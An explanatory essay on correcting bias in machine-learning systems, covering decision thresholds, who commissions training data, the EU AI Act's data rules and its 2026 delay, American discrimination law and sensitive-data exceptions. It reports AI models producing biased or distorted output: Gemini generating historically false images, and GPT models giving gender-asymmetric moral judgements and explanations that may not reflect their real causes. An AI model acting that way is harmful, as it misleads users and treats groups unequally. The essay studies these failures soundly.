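Repairing data takes time and is sometimes impossible. The loan officers may have retired, and nobody can relabel trillions of tokens of web text by hand. A bank that bought its model may never have had the training data. Changing a threshold takes minutes, and Cruz and Hardt found that well-chosen thresholds did as well as more elaborate methods on tabular data. Blum and Stangl proved that, under certain conditions, a lender can recover the right decisions from biased labels.

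In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) suggest that, for the sake of openness, developers train a model to estimate probabilities as accurately as possible and pursue fairness separately, when turning those estimates into decisions. Building a fairness requirement into training distorts the scores, so nobody can say exactly what a score of 0.6 means. A separate threshold is easier to understand. A lender can publish the rule "0.5 for group A and 0.4 for group B", and critics can argue about whether 0.4 is right.

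This argument is weaker for language models. Post-training changes many parameters at once, so developers have no single number to publish. They can publish the principles they train on, as Anthropic does, but outsiders have to test whether the model follows them. Developers can reverse post-training by going back to an earlier copy of the model, but they lose everything else the model learned after that copy was saved.

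The lender can correct its decisions now by moving a threshold, and retrain the model when it has collected enough labels it can trust. It needs some of those labels anyway to know how far to move the threshold, and it can use them to start a better dataset.

### The people who commission the data

In 2015, hundreds of Indigenous North American users lost their Facebook accounts because the company's software failed to recognise their names as real. Developers could add more Indigenous names to the training data or make the software less likely to flag a name. Miceli, Posada and Yang (2022), in *Studying Up Machine Learning Data*, argue that neither remedy addresses the main questions of who decides what a real name is and whether Facebook needs a real-name policy at all.

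Miceli and colleagues think the word "bias" encourages people to look for a technical fault and overlook the organisations that commission the data. Researchers who study biased annotators, for example, often assume that workers label according to their own opinions. Miceli and colleagues reply that clients set the categories and that workers who ignore instructions risk losing their jobs. If they are right, reducing "worker bias" may only bring the labels closer to the client's opinion.

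They also point out that a more accurate system can do more harm. Adding darker-skinned faces to a training set may improve face recognition, but police can then use it to watch communities they have a history of mistreating. Partnership on AI's *Fairer Algorithmic Decision-Making and Its Consequences* makes a similar point about scores that help courts decide whom to hold before trial. Most of the debate has been about whether the scores are biased, though the greater harm may be detaining people because of statistical correlations at all.

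The obvious reply is that people harmed by a biased system today need a remedy before anyone reforms the technology industry. Miceli and colleagues accept that removing bias sometimes reduces harm, and they want the two kinds of research to work together. The hospital algorithm supports both sides. Its manufacturer reduced the measured bias with a new label, without any change in ownership. But it did so after outside researchers had obtained scores and medical records that few patients or doctors could have compared.

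Their claim that data never represent an absolute truth is plausible for offensiveness, where any label reflects someone's standard, but harder to accept for loan repayment. If no label were more accurate than another, there would be no grounds for saying that the loan officers were wrong about group B. Some of the applicants they marked down would have repaid, and that is true no matter who owns the files.

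### Corrections that went too far

In February 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot produced pictures of Black people in Nazi uniforms. Google stopped it from generating images of people and explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Critics saw the pictures as evidence that the company was imposing its politics on users.

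The episode prompted Fulgu and Capraro (2024), in *Surprising gender biases in GPT*, to look for similar effects in OpenAI's models. They wrote 20 pairs of sentences in the style of a schoolchild, such as "My favorit color is pink!" and the same sentence with "blue". They asked each model ten times per sentence to imagine the writer's name, age and gender. The table shows how far the answers departed from the stereotype, from 0 (all matched it) to 1 (all were the opposite).

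| Model | Stereotypically feminine sentences | Stereotypically masculine sentences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4 | 0.04 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4o | 0.03 | 0.25 |

The models often described a girl who wanted to be a firefighter but never a boy who wanted to be a nurse. Some of this difference may be realistic, because plenty of girls like blue and play football, while boys face more disapproval for taking up activities associated with girls. But realism cannot explain every answer. In one sentence, the children had drawn themselves and the writer had drawn a boy, yet GPT-3.5 described the writer as a girl nine times out of ten. It gave diversity as a reason in five of those nine cases, although a model's explanation may not be the real cause of its answer.

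Fulgu and Capraro then asked GPT-4 whether various acts would be acceptable to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Harassing a woman scored 1.00, harassing a man 3.34 and sacrificing a person's life 3.61. In a more detailed story, a bomb disposal expert could obtain a disarming code only by kidnapping and beating an innocent person. These are the average scores for allowing the violence.

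| Expert | Victim is a man | Victim is a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 6.40 | 3.10 |
| Man | 3.85 | 1.75 |

The researchers think post-training caused this. One of their reasons is that the victim's gender made a large difference for abuse but no significant difference for torture, which is less central to debates about gender equality. Another is that GPT-4 treated men and women alike when asked to rank the same acts directly. They infer that trainers passed on a bias unintentionally.

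The evidence for the asymmetry is better than the evidence for its cause, because no base model was tested. Web pages that mention harassing or abusing women mostly condemn it, so a model could learn a strong reaction to those phrases in pretraining. Each moral question also had only one wording. Asking it 50 times measures how much the answers vary by chance, but doesn't show whether a small change of wording would remove the effect, as Khan and colleagues found it did for some survey questions.

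These models are old, but newer tests, such as the job-application experiments that Knowledge at Wharton describes, have also found reversed biases. Fulgu and Capraro want efforts at inclusion to cover everyone, and they do not conclude that developers should stop correcting models. Their method of swapping the genders and comparing the answers is a simple way to check whether those efforts do cover everyone.

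### Is an uncorrected model neutral?

Suppose that women are 45% of a country's doctors and 30% of the doctors in a set of training photographs. An image generator trained on the photographs exaggerates the imbalance, showing women in only 10% of its pictures of doctors. These figures are invented, but the experiment with cats and dogs produced the same kind of exaggeration. The developer could aim for 30%, to match the photographs, for 45%, to match the country, or for 50%, to treat men and women equally. Each choice involves a value judgement, but leaving the generator alone is hard to defend as neutral, because 10% matches neither the photographs nor the country.

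The mistake with the Nazi uniforms was different because the request had a historical answer. People can agree that the pictures were wrong whatever they think of Google's political views. Developers can judge a correction by its accuracy when facts determine the answer. "Draw a doctor" has no correct answer, so a developer has to choose a standard and should be able to state it.

An uncorrected model is not neutral, because the developer has already chosen which web pages to include, and once it knows about a leaning, keeping it is a decision too. A critic could still argue that adding a leaning on purpose is morally different from failing to remove one. A few companies train the chatbots that more than a billion people use, and deliberate training gives them a great deal of influence. That is a serious worry, but it is a better argument for publishing corrections and testing them on groups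 across the political spectrum than for avoiding them.

### An American rule about outputs and a European rule about data

The United States government has also accused developers of imposing their values. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures, and a model that said a user should not misgender someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. Fulgu and Capraro had reported nearly the same answer from GPT-4 in a pilot test the year before.

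The order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means putting accuracy first and admitting uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's outputs, unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. Companies can meet the transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. The White House budget office gave agencies guidance on the order in December 2025.

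The order therefore regulates the finished model's answers, and its neutrality principle targets what developers do on purpose, mostly in post-training and prompting. A model that absorbed an equally strong leaning from web text, without anyone intending it, would not obviously violate that principle. Training for neutrality also requires judgement, because developers have to decide which questions reasonable people disagree about. Few users would want a neutral answer on whether the Holocaust happened.

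The European Union regulates an earlier stage. Its 2024 AI Act places duties on developers of "high-risk" systems, including many used for lending and hiring. The current text, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Article 10*, requires developers to manage the data they use for training, validation and testing, including its annotation and labelling. They must examine the data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination or harm people's rights, health or safety, and take suitable measures against any they find. The data must be representative enough for the purpose and, as far as possible, free of errors.

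A rule that only banned errors in the data would have allowed the hospital's cost label, because the cost figures were correct. But Article 10 also requires developers to state what they assume the data measure. If a developer had written down "cost measures need for care", a reviewer could at least have questioned it.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. An amendment delaying them, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) says the rules for high-risk uses such as lending now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as machinery, on 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay is that European standards bodies missed their deadlines. By October 2026 they had published a standard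 on quality management but were still working on the others, so developers have little official guidance on what "representative enough" means.

### Separate thresholds in American law

A lender that sets a lower threshold for group B may break the law, even if this makes its decisions fairer by most measures. American law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination, which includes openly basing a decision on race or sex. Disparate impact is unjustified harm to a protected group from a rule that seems neutral. A lower threshold for group B reduces the risk of disparate impact that comes with using one threshold for everyone, but it treats applicants differently because of their group.

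The problem is clearest in hiring. Since 1991, the Civil Rights Act has barred employers from using different cut-off scores for different races or sexes on employment tests, and a hiring model's score may well count as such a test. In April 2025, an executive order told agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact law, which gives companies less reason to fear liability for unequal outcomes and more reason to fear it for separate thresholds.

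Lipton and colleagues separate the legal terms from the statistical ones. They call any formal difference in how a model treats groups "treatment disparity" and note that lawyers still debate when it is unlawful. Some people see treatment disparity as compensation for an earlier injustice that distorted the scores, while others see it as new discrimination against whoever loses a place.

### Models that ignore group membership

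One popular compromise uses group membership to penalise gaps between groups during training, but not to make decisions. Lipton and colleagues argue that this can produce decisions that are both less accurate and less equal than setting a separate threshold for each group.

They begin with an artificial hiring example in which past employers hired on experience alone. The men had about 11 years of experience on average and the women about 5, so employers hired far more men. The women also tended to have longer hair, which had not affected hiring. When the researchers trained a model to hire men and women at nearly equal rates without using gender, it gave higher scores to applicants with long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience and accepted some long-haired men whom the past employers had rejected for lack of experience.

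The general reason is simple. Suppose the lender wants to approve one more person from group B, and a correct decision is one that matches whether the person would repay. Approving someone whose chance of repaying is p, when p is below 0.5, raises the expected number of mistakes by

(1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p

Approving someone with a 48% chance of success adds 0.04 expected errors compared with rejecting them, while approving someone with a 30% chance adds 0.40. Using a separate threshold for each group approves the 48% applicant first. A model that cannot use group membership may favour applicants from postcodes where group B is common, and so approve the 30% applicant instead. Lipton and colleagues prove that, for any given approval rate in each group, no group-blind rule is more accurate than the best pair of thresholds.

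They also compared the approaches on five public datasets. The table shows one group's rate of positive predictions as a percentage of the other's, so 100 means equal rates. The thresholds in the last column give the same accuracy as the group-blind method.

| Prediction and groups | Ordinary model | Group-blind method | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income, by gender | 31 | 29 | 53 |
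| Response to marketing, by marital status | 82 | 102 | 100 |
| Credit default, by gender | 88 | 85 | 100 |
| Employees leaving, by marital status | 65 | 69 | 100 |
| Customers leaving, by marital status | 49 | 84 | 100 |

For credit default, the group-blind method made the rates less equal and reduced accuracy from 82% to 74%. The researchers attribute results like this to one method's approximations, so a better method might avoid them. The theorem applies more widely, but it assumes the developer knows each person's true probability, and it concerns equal approval rates rather than equal opportunity.

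Researchers tested the group-blind method on about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme, after adding bias by changing the labels of a quarter of the admitted women to rejections. The method raised women's admission rate from 71% to 78% of men's, but could not raise it further. It also changed 43 applicants from admitted to rejected, including five women whose other details, such as country and interests, made them look like male applicants. Separate thresholds for men and women could make the two rates almost equal while lowering accuracy by less than a percentage point.

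Ignoring group membership may not solve the legal problem. If an applicant's other details completely reveal their group, a flexible enough model can exactly reproduce separate thresholds for each group. Lipton and colleagues think such a model should be as legally suspect as one that uses group membership openly.

### Collecting sensitive data to find bias

Developers usually need to know who belongs to which group to find out whether there is a problem, whichever correction they prefer. The hospital researchers could compare Black and White patients only because the records included race. Partnership on AI describes why many organisations have no such records. Privacy law restricts collecting them, people may leave the question blank or answer inaccurately, and guesses from other information are often wrong. A company may also prefer not to know, since evidence of discrimination in its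 own files can make it legally liable if it has no plan to fix the problem.

Collecting the data also has risks. Someone may misuse the records or extend surveillance of the people in them, and official categories may not match how those people see themselves. Partnership on AI therefore rejects the idea that more data always leads to more fairness.

European law prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data, such as ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not special categories. The AI Act originally made an exception for developers of high-risk systems who needed the data to correct bias. IAPP's *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR*, written before the Act was amended, explains that a bank building a mortgage model could presumably use the exception, but a dating app could not because dating is not a high-risk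 use.

The 2026 amendment moved the exception from Article 10 to a new Article 4a. The exception now also covers developers of other AI systems and organisations that use systems they did not build, so a dating app or a bank that bought its model may qualify. Article 4a already applies, so that developers can prepare for the later deadlines.

An organisation may process the data only if doing so is strictly necessary and no other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, can do the job effectively. It must limit access, keep the data from other parties and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Europe's data-protection authorities had advised in January that the exception should stay narrow, according to Mondaq's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on simplifying AI rule implementation*. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, nevertheless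 says in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the amendment weakens or complicates the safeguards on sensitive data.

These conditions suit some corrections better than others. An audit can use a sample. If a lender approves 76% of group A and 46% of group B, it needs about 660 people from each group to measure the gap to within 5 percentage points, and it can then delete the records of their ethnicity. Retraining a model also requires the data only temporarily. With separate thresholds for each group, however, the lender needs to know every new applicant's group for as long as it uses them, which fits poorly with a duty to delete the data once the bias is corrected. European privacy rules, like American discrimination law, therefore give the lender a reason to prefer a model that makes decisions without using group membership, even where separate thresholds would treat the strongest applicants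 in group B better.
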